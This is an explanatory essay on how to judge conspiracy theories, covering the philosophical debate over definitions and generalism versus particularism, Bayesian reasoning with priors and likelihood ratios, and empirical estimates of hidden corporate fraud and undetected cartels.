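# How to Tell an Unsupported Conspiracy Theory from a Hypothesis the Evidence Calls For

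## What counts as a conspiracy theory, and what is being judged

In the broadest sense, a conspiracy theory is an explanation of an event in which a conspiracy is a main cause. People have proposed such theories about the assassination of John F. Kennedy in 1963, the attacks of 11 September 2001 and many epidemics. Psychologists mostly study why people believe these theories, while philosophers have tended to ask when people should believe them.

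Two examples show why that is hard to answer. In June 1972, men working for President Richard Nixon's re-election campaign broke into the Democratic Party's offices in the Watergate building in Washington, and Nixon and his aides hid their part in the affair for two years, until he resigned. The second example is the claim that NASA, the American space agency, staged the first moon landing in 1969. Both involve much the same allegation, that powerful people did something in secret and lied about it, but only Watergate deserves belief. Accepting or rejecting every such claim would get one of the two wrong, so the allegation of a secret plot can't be what distinguishes them.

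### Two senses of the phrase

Dentith (2016), in *When inferring to a conspiracy might be the best explanation*, sets three conditions for a conspiracy: agents have a plan, they have taken steps to minimise public awareness of what they are doing, and they want some end. A lobbying campaign that works in the open fails the second condition. A price-fixing cartel and friends planning a surprise party both meet all three.

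The secrecy condition requires conspirators to try to keep their plot secret, but they need not succeed. The philosopher Pete Mandik has argued that Watergate is not a proper example of a conspiracy because the secret came out. Dentith replies that by this standard nobody could ever have good evidence of a conspiracy, so believing in one would be irrational by definition. The plot also does not have to go as planned. The Watergate burglars were conspirators even though they wanted an advantage over the Democrats and ended up helping to end a presidency.

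This leads to the neutral definition, which most philosophers in the field prefer, that a conspiracy theory is any explanation of an event that cites a conspiracy as a salient cause. By this definition, the accepted account of 11 September, that members of al-Qaeda secretly planned the attacks, is a conspiracy theory. The pejorative definition also requires the explanation to be defective. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Conspiracy Theories* gives the example of Wikipedia's 2019 wording, which limited the term to cases "when other explanations are more probable". That wording excludes the accepted account of Watergate.

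Napolitano and Reuter (2021), in *What is a Conspiracy Theory?*, ran five studies to find out which sense of the term ordinary English speakers have in mind. They first asked 50 people to list three conditions for being a conspiracy theory, and three coders sorted the 150 answers. Depending on the coder, 66% to 74% of participants had an evaluative notion of the term, with answers such as "lack of evidence" or "farfetched". About a third used insulting words such as "crazy". Only eleven people mentioned a cover-up, and only four mentioned a conspiracy. In the next study, 101 people read that a woman had described a theory as either a conspiracy theory or a scientific theory, then rated her attitude to it from −3 (negative) to 3 (positive). The ratings averaged −1.06 for "conspiracy theory" and +1.29 for "scientific theory". Napolitano and Reuter then collected 68,640 comments from the discussion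 site Reddit. Of the 50 adjectives that most often came directly before "conspiracy theory", 25 were negative and 8 positive, compared with 6 negative and 13 positive for "theory" alone.

Harris (2022), in *Some problems with particularism*, doubts that these results settle what the phrase means. Most people dislike mosquitoes, but "unpleasant" is not part of what "mosquito" means, and people may likewise think poorly of conspiracy theories without poor quality being part of the definition. If it were, Harris adds, "crazy conspiracy theory" would be nearly redundant. The 50 people in the first study may also have listed typical features of such theories, whatever the instructions asked for.

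The two remaining studies are harder to explain away. In one, 161 people read a conversation in which Luke says that an Inca temple was built by aliens or, in another version, by a people called the Chancas. Luke explains the lack of evidence either by an Inca cover-up or by the passage of time. When he alleged no plot, people found the label "conspiracy theory" fitting for the alien story (an average of +1.25 on the same scale) but unfitting for the Chanca story. Alleging a cover-up raised the ratings, so the plot matters too. In the last study, 163 people read a version of Watergate set in Argentina in the 1980s, along with a statement that the accusation against the president was true or that it was false. Most declined to call the accusation a conspiracy theory when it was true but used the label when it was false. Napolitano and Reuter report that it made no reliable difference whether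 most Argentinians believed the accusation, but the two statistics they print for that comparison contradict each other, so it is safer to draw no conclusion from it.

They conclude that the pejorative sense is more common and that roughly a third of people use the phrase descriptively. Even on Harris's more cautious reading, people use both senses, which is enough to cause confusion. A listener hears that a claim alleges a plot, classes it as a conspiracy theory in the neutral sense, recalls that conspiracy theories are baseless in the pejorative sense, and concludes that the claim is baseless without looking at any evidence. Napolitano and Reuter would avoid this by keeping "conspiracy theory" for epistemically defective cases and calling the rest "conspiratorial explanations". The neutral sense is more convenient for people who have yet to judge a claim, because they can apply the pejorative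 one only after judging it.

### From Popper to Keeley

The philosophical debate began with Karl Popper, who attacked what he called "the conspiracy theory of society" in *The Open Society and Its Enemies*. This was the idea that explaining a social phenomenon requires finding the people who planned it. Popper granted that conspiracies happen, but he thought that few succeed, because little in social life turns out as anyone intended. He thought social science should explain the consequences nobody foresaw.

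Charles Pigden replied to Popper half a century later in *Popper Revisited, or What is Wrong with Conspiracy Theories?* (1995). Pigden accepts Popper's criticism of the theory that plots drive the whole of history, but denies that it matters much, because no sane person holds that theory. One can reject it and still think that plots are common. Pigden also weakens the familiar advice to prefer the cock-up to the conspiracy by pointing out that many cock-ups are failed conspiracies.

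Keeley (1999), in *Of Conspiracy Theories*, tried to separate good theories from bad by listing five features that the unwarranted ones share. Such a theory contradicts an official or obvious account, attributes nefarious intentions to the plotters, ties together events that seem unrelated, and claims to reveal a closely guarded secret. Its main support comes from errant data, meaning facts that the accepted account leaves unexplained or that seem to contradict it. Keeley's running example is the 1995 bombing of a federal building in Oklahoma City. Early news reports that a federal agency had received a warning went unexplained, and it seemed out of character for a competent terrorist to drive away, as Timothy McVeigh did, in a car without licence plates.

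Keeley shows that the list also fits warranted conspiracy theories. Watergate has all five features, and so does the Iran-Contra affair of the 1980s, in which Reagan administration officials secretly sold arms to Iran and passed money to Nicaraguan rebels whom Congress had forbidden them to fund. He concludes that no set of criteria can separate warranted from unwarranted conspiracy theories before anyone looks at the evidence in the particular case. In his view, an unwarranted theory goes wrong over time, as its defenders have to distrust more and more people and institutions to keep believing it.

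Keeley also distinguishes whether a conspiracy theory is true from whether a person is warranted in believing it. Conspirators know about their plot from the start, but a newspaper reader does not, so a theory can be true before the reader is warranted in believing it. Warrant depends on the evidence a person has, so it can change over time even though the facts about the plot do not.

### Generalism and particularism

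In 2010 Joel Buenting and Jason Taylor named two attitudes that had been forming since Popper. Generalists hold that conspiracy theories as a class deserve suspicion before anyone examines their details, while particularists hold that each theory must be judged on its own evidence. Most philosophers who write on the subject call themselves particularists, and hardly any call themselves generalists.

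Boudry and Napolitano (2023), in *Why We Should Stop Talking about Generalism and Particularism*, argue that two people could agree about every actual case and still land in opposite camps because they define "conspiracy theory" differently. If the term is neutral, particularism is trivially true, since everybody who has heard of Watergate accepts that some conspiracy theories are well supported. If the definition includes irrationality, generalism is trivially true. Boudry and Napolitano would separate the verbal question of whether to adopt the neutral sense or the everyday one from the question of whether the bad theories share a common flaw or go wrong in different ways.

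The particularists Dentith and Tsapos (2024) object, in *Why We Should Talk about Generalism and Particularism*, that philosophers argued for the neutral definition rather than simply stipulating it. The argument was that we can't find out what is wrong with believing conspiracy theories if we start by assuming that something is. They add that particularists disagree among themselves about the definition, for instance over surprise parties. Hill (2024), in *Where Are the Generalists?*, replies that disagreement among particularists is no evidence that they disagree with anyone else, and Hill seems right about that. The only difference Hill finds between the camps is over whether anything is gained by calling Watergate a conspiracy theory. But the philosopher Kurtis Hagen, in a comment printed with the particularists' reply, makes a fair point about people outside academic philosophy. Many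 of them use the phrase to get a claim dismissed without ever saying what they mean by it, so they behave as generalists whatever they would say if asked.

A real disagreement remains about whether anything besides the evidence for and against a particular theory should count against believing it. Harris thinks something should. He argues that theories which allege a conspiracy and conflict with what recognised experts say have a poor record, so a new one deserves scepticism, which good evidence can overturn. Noordhof (2025), in *Sub-Category Generalism About Conspiracy Theories*, defends a narrower position. It holds that certain features, such as conflict with a well-supported official account, make it a mistake to believe a theory unless something outweighs them, even though they aren't evidence about the alleged plot itself. Noordhof compares this to the situation of a very tired person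 who knows that tiredness breeds overconfidence, and so has reason to distrust any conclusion they have just reached. Thorpe and Kallestrup (2025), in *Genuine Generalism*, agree that the old dispute is merely verbal. They try to revive it by analysing the everyday concept, and settle on a definition under which the testimony of people better placed to know undermines a conspiracy theory, so that generalism follows.

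At a philosophy conference in July 2026, Dentith and Pigden (2026) posed a dilemma for all such views, mainly targeting Harris. They argued that an initial suspicion mild enough for evidence to overturn is too weak to justify the dismissive attitude that generalists encourage, while one strong enough to justify that attitude is false. The strength of this objection depends on how much an initial suspicion can change the final verdict, and there is a standard way to work that out.

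### Prior, likelihood ratio, posterior

The prior probability of a claim is how probable it is before one counts the evidence in question. The posterior probability is how probable it is afterwards. What takes one to the other is the likelihood ratio: how probable the evidence is if the claim is true, divided by how probable it is if the rival explanation is true. Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability theory, is simplest in the form of odds:

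posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose a certain kind of accusation is true one time in a hundred, so the prior odds are 1 to 99. Someone then finds a document that is 20 times as likely to exist if the accusation is true as if it is false. The posterior odds are 20 to 99, which is a probability of 20/(20 + 99), or about 17%. Counting cases gives the same answer. Out of 10,000 such accusations, 100 are true and 9,900 are false. If this sort of document turns up for 60% of the true ones and 3% of the false ones, a ratio of 20, then 60 true accusations and 297 false ones have a document behind them. About 17% of those 357 accusations are true.

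People who hear "20 times as likely" often expect a much higher figure, but the low prior holds the result down. With a prior of one in ten, the same document would raise the probability to about 69%. Harris and the particularists are arguing over this effect, because a poor track record is an argument for a low prior, and the prior can decide the matter when the evidence is middling. It hardly matters when the evidence is overwhelming, since a likelihood ratio of 2,000 gives 95% from the lower prior and more than 99% from the higher one. A defeasible suspicion can therefore be correct and still make a practical difference, which partly answers Dentith and Pigden. But it doesn't excuse leaving the evidence unread, which was their complaint about the dismissive attitude, because the probability can't be calculated without the likelihood ratio.

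The same rule separates unsupported speculation from a hypothesis the evidence calls for. A claim of a plot is unsupported speculation when the evidence offered for it is about as likely under rival explanations. The likelihood ratio is then close to 1, and the odds barely change, however much evidence there is. The evidence calls for a hypothesis when it is so much more likely under that hypothesis than under its rivals that the claim deserves either belief or a proper investigation.

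### Set aside, investigate, believe

Arguments about conspiracy theories often fail to distinguish between believing a claim and investigating it. In *Conspiracy Theories and the Conventional Wisdom*, Pigden says the received opinion is that one should neither believe conspiracy theories nor investigate them, and he argues that it is sometimes permissible to do both. Separating belief from investigation leaves three possible verdicts on a claim. One can set it aside unless something new turns up, investigate it without believing it, or believe it.

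The accusation at 17% has only about a one-in-six chance of being true, so nobody should believe it. It may still be worth investigating, if the chance of finding something, multiplied by the value of finding it, exceeds the effort of looking. A one-in-six chance that a carmaker is hiding a lethal fault in a car on sale easily justifies a few weeks of testing, while the same chance that a film star has secretly married justifies very little. A particularist can therefore decline to investigate most conspiracy theories, as the philosopher Alexios Stamatiadis-Bréhier remarks in another comment on the reply by Dentith and Tsapos.

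All three verdicts are provisional. In June 1972, a reader who knew that one of the Watergate burglars worked for Nixon's campaign had good reason to want an investigation but little reason to believe that the president was involved. By August 1974, when the public could read transcripts of Nixon discussing the cover-up, belief was the only reasonable verdict. Keeley warns against giving up too early in cases like this one. Nixon, and Oliver North in the Iran-Contra affair, obstructed the people who suspected them, and those people were right for some time before they could show it.

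## Stating the claim and estimating how common such misconduct is

Anyone who wants to set a prior probability has to say exactly which claim it is for. Most allegations of a plot combine several claims, and people who argue about one often have different parts of it in mind. In November 2006 Alexander Litvinenko, a former Russian security officer who had fled to London, drank tea containing polonium-210, a rare radioactive metal, and died about three weeks later. Laboratory tests showed that the polonium had killed him. Who poisoned the tea, whether the poisoners acted for the Russian state and whether President Vladimir Putin approved are separate questions, and the evidence on each is weaker than on the one before. Sir Robert Owen, the judge who ran the British public inquiry, was sure which two men had put the polonium in the teapot, but said only that Putin had "probably" approved the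 killing.

Dentith points out that every serious explanation of this death involves a conspiracy. Even the rival theory, that Russian dissidents staged the murder to incriminate Putin, is consistent with the same poisoners and the same poison. So someone can be certain that there was a plot and still be unsure who was behind it.

### Splitting the claim

An allegation of this kind usually answers some or all of five questions: what happened, who did it, whether they meant to, whether they covered it up, and who else knew. Good evidence for one answer can easily lead people to believe the others. Dentith (2017), in *Conspiracy theories on the basis of the evidence*, mentions that the office of the CIA's inspector general deleted its only copy of a 6,700-page report on the agency's torture of prisoners. Nobody disputes the deletion, but the office called it a clerical error, and the deletion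 alone can't show whether that is true.

An argument about whether there was a cover-up also can't be settled until someone specifies who was deceived. In the Tuskegee study, US government doctors left black men with syphilis untreated for decades to watch the disease develop. They deceived the patients but, as Dentith notes, published their results openly in medical journals.

People often forget to ask whether the plot caused the event. A builder may have bribed a safety inspector, but if the bridge fell in an earthquake that no bridge of its kind could have survived, the bribe doesn't explain the collapse. Dentith makes this a separate requirement, so a conspiracy theory needs evidence that the conspiracy existed and evidence that it caused the event.

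Splitting a claim into parts also shows how much someone must believe to accept it. Suppose a town's tap water contains an industrial solvent. A campaigner says that the local chemical plant leaked it, that the managers knew, that they hid the test results, and that the regulator also knew and kept quiet. Nobody disputes the contamination, but the campaigner's four claims are uncertain. If each is 50% likely when the ones before it are true, the chance that all four are true is about 6%.

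| Part of the claim | Probability, given the parts above | Probability of the whole story so far |
|---|---|---|
| The plant was the source | 50% | 50% |
| The managers knew at the time | 50% | 25% |
| They hid the test results | 50% | 12.5% |
| The regulator knew and kept quiet | 50% | about 6% |

If a story has four independent parts, each with an even chance of being true, the full story has one chance in sixteen. Adding a part can never raise the probability, because whenever the longer story is true, the shorter one is true too. But detail makes a story feel more convincing, and people often rate the longer version as more probable, an error psychologists call the conjunction fallacy. Robert Brotherton and Christopher French argued in 2014 that believers in conspiracy theories are especially prone to it.

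Each figure in the middle column is the probability of that part if the earlier parts are true. Managers who knew of a leak had a motive to hide the results, so the third part might be 80% likely, while a regulator's silence is only 20% likely. The whole story then has a probability of 4%. Evidence for a later part can also make the earlier ones more likely. A memo ordering staff to shred the test results would make it almost certain that the managers knew, and much more likely that the plant was the source.

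An innocent account with four uncertain steps loses probability in the same way as a conspiracy theory, and nobody at the start of 1972 would have thought the whole story of Watergate likely. A campaigner who proves that the plant leaked the solvent has established only the first part of the claim and still needs separate evidence for the accusation against the regulator.

### Why the usual prior may be too low

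Dentith shows how much the prior matters by imagining two worlds, one where 99% of people cheat on their partners and one where 99% are faithful. Suppose someone in each world finds a hotel receipt that is ten times as likely to turn up if their partner is cheating as if not. The receipt raises the probability of cheating from 1% to about 9% in the faithful world, and from 99% to 99.9% in the unfaithful one. It is equally good evidence in both worlds, but only the person in the unfaithful world should believe that their partner is cheating.

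Dentith argues that people who think conspiracies are rare do so because they refuse to count the known ones. According to Dentith, Popper held that the Holocaust was not an example of a conspiracy theory because people knew about it and it had failed. Others hold that an explanation stops being a conspiracy theory once officials endorse it. Under both rules, an allegation stops counting as a conspiracy theory once someone proves it. Suppose investigators examine 100 allegations, prove 20, and leave 80 open, two of which are true. The share that are true is 22%, but anyone who calls the 20 proven cases "history" and counts only the rest will get 2.5%.

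An estimate of how common such misconduct is could omit a lot of history. Dentith cites Kathryn Olmsted's *Real Enemies*, which recounts a century of secret plots by American officials. In 1964, President Lyndon Johnson's administration justified widening the Vietnam War by citing an attack on American ships in the Gulf of Tonkin that had not happened. When Edward Snowden revealed in 2013 how much data the National Security Agency was collecting, many people who had thought claims of such surveillance far-fetched had to raise their estimates.

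This argument is sound, but it shows only the direction of the mistake, not its size. Dentith concedes that the true rate is an empirical question and that nobody knows the answer. The neutral definition also includes many irrelevant cases, such as surprise parties. People organise a great many of those, but we can't infer from that how often governments murder their critics. Dentith accepts that the prior has to fit the kind of event. A conspiracy is a reasonable suspicion in a political scandal but a poor explanation for repeatedly missed deliveries.

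Popper's own reason for a low prior was that few plots achieve their aims. He was thinking mostly of grand aims, such as directing the course of a nation, and about those he was probably right. But fixing the price of cement is much easier. A plot can also succeed by staying hidden, and the list of known plots can't show how often that happens, because it leaves out the plots that stayed hidden.

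### The record of failed theories

Harris accepts that people often conspire but still thinks a conspiracy theory should start with a low probability. Harris defines a conspiracy theory as one that alleges a plot and contradicts the consensus of the relevant experts, meaning people with the appropriate credentials and positions, whether or not they are reliable. By this definition, the accepted account of 11 September is not a conspiracy theory, but the claim that the US government blew up the towers is. Whether a claim qualifies can also change over time. The claim that the National Security Agency was spying on Americans in bulk may once have been a conspiracy theory, but it no longer is.

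Some philosophers of science reason that since most past scientific theories turned out to be false, today's probably are too. Harris applies the same reasoning to conspiracy theories, where it works better, because science may be getting closer to the truth over time and there is no sign that conspiracy theories are. Harris supports the premise that most conspiracy theories have been false mainly by pointing to how many there are. When the container ship *Ever Given* blocked the Suez Canal in March 2021, people soon linked it to Hillary Clinton. When Donald Trump gave a farewell address in front of 17 flags, followers of QAnon, a movement built around the supposed revelations of an insider called "Q", noted that Q is the seventeenth letter of the alphabet. Other followers decided that Joe Biden was a hologram, a clone or the actor James Woods. When theories contradict one another like this,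 at most one of them can be true.

The premise is hard to doubt, but its implications for any particular claim are less clear. Harris admits that nobody can count conspiracy theories precisely, because it isn't settled how many people must believe an allegation before it counts, or when two versions are the same theory. If every passing rumour counts, the share of theories that turn out true can be as low as one likes. Harris also anticipates the objection that preposterous theories shouldn't discredit sensible ones, and replies that one can tell them apart only by examining their details, which comes after setting the prior.

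That reply is weaker than it looks, because people hear a theory together with its details. Someone who hears that a listed company has inflated its profits knows that the claim is about accounting. They have no reason to start from the success rate of all theories that contradict experts when the success rate of accounting claims is much more informative. Harris's argument is strongest for claims that have no better comparison group, such as a new theory about who is secretly running the world.

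Dentith and Harris disagree less than they seem to, because Dentith is estimating how often people conspire, while Harris is estimating how often a certain sort of accusation is true. A country can have thousands of hidden frauds and mostly false accusations if the accusers pick the wrong targets. Improving on both arguments requires measuring how common particular kinds of misconduct are, including cases nobody has exposed.

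### Estimating the frauds that nobody finds

The best estimate of how common corporate fraud is comes from the aftermath of the accounting scandal at the energy company Enron. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, was one of the five big American accounting firms and audited about a fifth of the country's large listed companies. After the scandal broke in late 2001, suspicion fell on Andersen's other clients. They had to find new auditors, who had every reason to examine the books closely, while journalists and short sellers (investors who profit when a share price falls) looked for the next scandal. Executives who had started a fraud before then could not have anticipated this scrutiny.

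Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023), in *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, saw that this made it possible to estimate how much fraud normally stays hidden. Suppose Andersen's clients had been about as honest as everyone else's, and suppose the extra scrutiny exposed all of their frauds. If three times as many frauds per company then came to light among them as among other companies, the others must have been hiding two frauds for every one that surfaced. In general:

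share of frauds that normally come to light = rate of exposed fraud at other companies ÷ rate at former Andersen clients

They compared 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 other companies, all with assets above $750 million, and counted frauds that began before the end of November 2001 and surfaced by the end of 2003. The share depended on what they counted as fraud. It was 29% for securities fraud that auditors detected, 34% for companies that had to correct their accounts for more than clerical errors, 47% for investors' lawsuits, and 52% for enforcement actions by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the US stock market. Their best estimate is 33%, with a 95% confidence interval from 24% to 45%, and pools the two kinds of misconduct that a new auditor was most likely to find.

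The comparison would mislead if Andersen was a bad auditor with bad clients. Dyck and colleagues looked at eight measures of fraud and accounting manipulation for 1998 to 2000 and found none on which Andersen's clients were significantly worse. They repeated the comparison for 2004 to 2006, when the special attention had faded, and again found no significant difference. The estimate also assumes that scrutiny exposed every fraud, which is certainly false. If some frauds at Andersen's old clients stayed hidden, the share that normally comes to light is below a third. Both figures come from small samples. The 29% figure rests on 21 frauds, and the 34% figure rests on 168 corrected accounts, not all of which were dishonest.

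In an average year between 1998 and 2005, about 3.4% of these large companies were committing a securities fraud that later surfaced in a lawsuit. Securities fraud here means misleading investors about something that matters to the share price. Dividing 3.4% by 0.33 to account for frauds that did not surface gives a total of roughly 10%, with an interval from 7% to 14%. The frauds in the lawsuits are alleged, because the companies settled before any court ruled on whether the deception was deliberate.

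Dyck and colleagues report that other methods give similar or higher figures. At 12% of listed companies, executives or directors received share options on the day of the month when the price was lowest, which suggests that somebody chose the date afterwards. A survey of 169 finance chiefs of public companies implied that about 18% of companies manage their earnings to misrepresent their performance.

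Suppose 10% of 4,000 large companies, or 400, are cheating, and a third of the cheats, about 133, get caught. That leaves 267 undetected cheats among the 3,867 companies with a clean record, or about 7%. Bayes' rule gives the same result. A cheat is two-thirds as likely as an honest company to have a clean record, so a clean record lowers the odds of cheating from 1:9 to 2:27. It is some evidence of honesty, but it only reduces the probability of cheating from 10% to 7%. Using the ends of the study's confidence intervals, the 7% could be anywhere from 4% to 11%.

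The 7% is slightly low for a company where no fraud has been discovered so far. The third of frauds that come to light include some that will be discovered only years from now, at companies that still look honest today. The right figure for a real company on a given day is therefore between 7% and 10%. That is much too low to justify accusing anyone, but it is high enough that serious evidence against a respectable company deserves attention.

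### How many cartels get caught?

Price-fixing is a purer example of conspiracy than accounting fraud, since rival firms have to agree with one another and hide the agreement from their customers. The newest estimate comes from *Probability of Cartel Detection* (Galano and García Oré, 2026), which studied cartels that the Peruvian competition authority had punished since 1992 and put the chance of detection at 18% to 31% a year, with a midpoint of 25%. Earlier studies listed in the paper used the same kind of model and gave about 13% to 17% a year in the United States, 13% in the European Union and 11% in Spain.

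The method estimates a cartel's chance of ending in any given year from the average lifetime of known cartels, assuming that chance is the same for every cartel. An average of six years, for example, implies about 15% a year. But researchers know the lifetimes only of cartels that the authorities caught. If nine cartels in ten dissolved without anyone hearing of them, the remaining tenth would still have lasted about six years on average, and the method would still give 15%. Galano and García Oré therefore treat their figure as an upper bound on the true rate.

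Ormosi (2011), in *A tip of the iceberg?*, estimated how often the European Commission catches firms in cartels by adapting a technique that ecologists use on wild animals. They catch some fish, mark them, put them back and cast the net again. If 10% of the marked fish turn up in the second catch, the net catches about 10% of the fish each time. Ormosi treated firms as the fish and Commission investigations as the net, using data on 110 cartel cases involving 492 firms, 94 of them repeat offenders. If the Commission caught a firm in the first year and again in the third, the firm must still have been catchable in the second year, when the Commission missed it. Combining all such histories gave a detection rate that was below 20% in all but three of the years from 1985 to 2005 and often below 10%.

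This too is an upper bound, since firms that the Commission has never caught are presumably harder to catch than those it has. The results also suggest that firms react to being caught. The chance that a firm remained catchable into the next year was 29% just after a capture and 88% at other times. Firms that were no longer catchable had shut down, stopped fixing prices or learned to hide it better, and it isn't possible to tell from the data which.

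All these figures are rates per year, not the share of cartels that ever get caught. They are easy to misread because Ormosi writes in the abstract that "less than one-fifth of all cartels are discovered", and makes much the same statement about firms in the abstract of the journal version, *A tip of the iceberg?* (2013). If a 15% yearly chance really applied to every cartel, one that ran for six years would have a 62% chance of getting caught. Since the 15% is an upper bound, the share that is ever caught could be far smaller, and nobody has a good estimate of it. Davies and Ormosi compare financial harm instead, and cautiously conclude that undetected cartels do at least twice as much as detected ones.

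Cartels were legal in Finland until the 1990s, and firms could register them with the authorities. According to the American Economic Association, economists who studied more than 900 registered cartels estimated that over 90% of Finnish manufacturing firms belonged to one by the end of the 1980s. An openly registered cartel isn't a conspiracy, but the Finnish record suggests that nearly all firms are tempted to collude, and that the prospect of punishment keeps collusion less common elsewhere. A claim of price-fixing therefore deserves a higher prior in a country with weak enforcement.

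### What people admit and what people report

Anonymous surveys can also reveal hidden misconduct. When Daniele Fanelli pooled surveys of scientists in 2009, about 2% of respondents admitted that they had fabricated, falsified or altered data at least once. In surveys that asked about colleagues, about 14% said they knew of someone who had falsified data. The true rate probably lies between these figures, since some people who falsified data won't admit it even anonymously, and several respondents may be describing the same colleague.

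Gowri Gopalakrishna and colleagues published a larger Dutch survey in 2022, using a method that made it safer to admit misconduct. A chance device tells some respondents which answer to give, so a "yes" doesn't show that a respondent committed misconduct, but the survey team knows how often the device does this and can work out the overall rate. About 4% of respondents had fabricated data in the previous three years, and about 4% had falsified it. These figures are useful for judging an accusation against a single scientist but less useful for judging a claim of conspiracy, because one person can invent data without telling anyone.

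The rate of misconduct is different from the rate at which accusations of it are true, though people often confuse the two. In the earlier example, 400 of 4,000 companies cheat. If online campaigners accuse 200 companies out of a dislike unrelated to who is cheating, about 20 of the accusations will be right. If 200 accountants who have seen the books accuse their own employers, perhaps 150 will be right. Misconduct is equally common in both cases, but about 10% of the campaigners' accusations are true, compared with about 75% of the accountants'. Knowing that 10% of large companies commit fraud is therefore little help in judging a particular accusation without also knowing who is making it and how that person would know.

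An unfiltered count of accusations measures how readily people sue rather than how common misconduct is. When a big company's share price drops sharply, specialist lawyers file suits almost automatically and then search the financial reports for something misleading. To remove frivolous cases, Dyck and colleagues left out suits that judges dismissed and suits that settled for less than $3 million, a sum that may only cover the lawyers' fees and spare the company some embarrassment.

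Official watchdogs also filter complaints, and many publish a substantiation rate, the share they uphold. This is the closest available measure of how often accusations are true, but it errs in both directions. An investigator may uphold a false complaint, and far more often will drop a true one for lack of proof, time or interest. The SEC received six substantive complaints about the financier Bernard Madoff and failed to act on them while he continued one of the largest frauds in history. A tally based on whether the agency acted would count all six as unsubstantiated. The SEC also cannot pursue every case. Between 2001 and 2014 it issued about 54 accounting enforcement releases a year, compared with an average of 220 class actions by investors.

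A watchdog that upholds 20% of the complaints it receives has not shown that the other 80% were false. The 20% also describes only that watchdog's complaints, most of which will be about ordinary matters such as a delayed payment or a rude official, so it can't serve as the prior for a claim that the watchdog's own director is taking bribes.

### Choosing the reference class

All of these figures are base rates, and how useful a base rate is depends on the group of cases used to calculate it. Choosing that group is difficult because every claim belongs to many groups, each with its own rate. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. For example, if an anonymous source accuses a bank of hiding its losses and the regulator rejects the claim, the accusation could be grouped with accusations of fraud, accusations against banks, accusations from anonymous sources or claims that regulators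 reject.

The corporate study's estimates vary widely depending on how misconduct is defined. In an average year, about 2.5% of large companies were committing the kind of fraud that auditors detect, 8% were doing something that could lead to SEC enforcement, and 41% were misreporting their accounts in some way beyond clerical error. The estimates also vary by year. The share of companies committing securities fraud averaged 10%, but it rose to almost 15% in 2000 and 2001, around the peak of the stock market boom, and fell to 7% by 2004.

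A document with a likelihood ratio of 20 would raise a starting probability of 2.5% to 34%, one of 10% to 69%, and one of 41% to 93%. Stating the claim precisely removes most of this range. Someone who says that a company's accounts contain a material error should start near 41%. Someone who says that its executives deceived the shareholders should start nearer 10%, and should not use the higher figure just because the two categories have similar names.

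Dentith argues that the prior also depends on how "conspired" a society is, meaning how common conspiracies are there at the time. New Zealanders may reasonably expect fewer plots than Romanians do. Likewise, a suspiciously convenient piece of police evidence deserves more doubt in a case from the 1970s, when police planted evidence more often, than in one from today. This is right in principle, but people may apply it by using their general mood about their country instead of an estimate. A person who distrusts the government can easily conclude that they live in a conspired society, and will then find new claims plausible.

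The usual advice is to pick the narrowest class that still contains enough well-documented cases to estimate a rate. The class of "large American companies in a stock market boom" has thousands of members, while "energy companies in Houston with a famous chief executive" may have three, and if one of them was Enron, the resulting rate of 33% is meaningless. When two reasonable classes give different rates, it is best to do the calculation with both. The choice of class matters only if the verdicts differ, in which case the evidence isn't strong enough to settle the case without more investigation.

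It is easy to count the same evidence twice when estimating how likely misconduct is. Suppose a company's auditor resigns suddenly, and someone suspects fraud. They can start from the rate of fraud at all large companies and treat the resignation as evidence, or they can start from the higher rate among companies whose auditors have resigned. If they start from the higher rate and then also treat the resignation as evidence, they will be far too confident.

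Nearly everyone's sense of these rates also comes from exposed cases, which makes misconduct look rarer than it is, as the work on fraud and cartels suggests. Exposed cases are also unrepresentative, because clumsy or spectacular schemes are more likely to come out. Someone who has learned about fraud from films about Enron may miss the dull kind, in which a few managers bring forward next quarter's sales. Multiplying the number of known cases by three corrects for the undercount but not for this bias.

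The estimate that two frauds in three stay hidden came from comparing two groups of companies, so it is not evidence that any particular company is hiding one. The 10% figure already includes hidden frauds. A person who starts from 10% and then adds "and most fraud is never discovered" as a further argument against one company is counting the hidden cases twice.

### From small frauds to vast plots

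The measured rates all concern small groups with a simple motive, either some executives at one company or the sales managers of a few competing firms. They are little help in judging much larger claims, though people often cite such cases to support them. For example, it is well documented that drug companies have hidden unfavourable trials. This helps estimate how likely it is that other companies have done the same, but it adds hardly any support to the claim that doctors, regulators and universities around the world are jointly hiding the truth about vaccines.

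Michael Barkun, a political scientist, sorts alleged conspiracies by scale. Event conspiracies have a limited aim, such as an assassination. Systemic conspiracies have a broad aim, such as control of a country, and superconspiracies link many plots into one. Barkun thinks belief in event conspiracies can be rational, but belief in the other two kinds typically is not. Dentith objects that a theory's size is not evidence against it and shows only that evidence for it may be harder to supply. But the conjunction rule gives a reason to assign a superconspiracy a lower probability before weighing any evidence. A superconspiracy includes all its smaller plots plus the claim that somebody coordinates them, so it can't be more probable than its least probable part. How long a large group can keep a secret is a separate question that depends on how secrets get out.

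A plot becomes less probable as it requires more separate decisions to take part, and the number of decisions can be very different from the number of people involved. If ten independent institutions each had a 50% chance of joining a plot, given that the earlier ones had joined, the chance that all ten joined would be about one in a thousand. But an agency with 30,000 staff may need only one decision at the top, after which most employees do their ordinary work and few see the whole plot. For a large alleged plot, it helps to list the bodies that would have had to agree independently and to ask what each stood to gain.

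## Comparing the claim with its rival explanations

A prior probability sets a claim's starting odds. Those odds then rise or fall depending on how well the claim predicts the evidence compared with other explanations of the same event, so anyone judging an alleged plot needs a list of those explanations. The official account belongs on the list, but sometimes neither officials nor their critics have proposed the right explanation.

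### The usual rivals

Suppose a fire destroys a company's warehouse a week before tax inspectors were due to examine the records inside. People may suspect that the directors agreed to burn the evidence. But faulty wiring may have caused the fire, or a worker may have left a heater on by mistake. Either way the timing would be a coincidence, which is easier to believe if the inspectors came every few months. A clerk who had been stealing from the company may have started the fire alone, which would be a crime but not a conspiracy. Or a competitor may have paid arsonists, which would be a different conspiracy.

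Leaving rival explanations off the list can badly distort the result. Suppose the starting probabilities are 80% for an accident or blunder, 10% for the directors, 5% for the clerk and 5% for the competitor. Investigators then find traces of petrol, which are 90% likely after arson and 2% likely after an accident. Multiplying each starting probability by the matching likelihood gives weights of 1.6, 9, 4.5 and 4.5, so the directors' share is 9 out of 19.6, or 46%. Comparing the directors only with an accident would have given 9 out of 10.6, or 85%.

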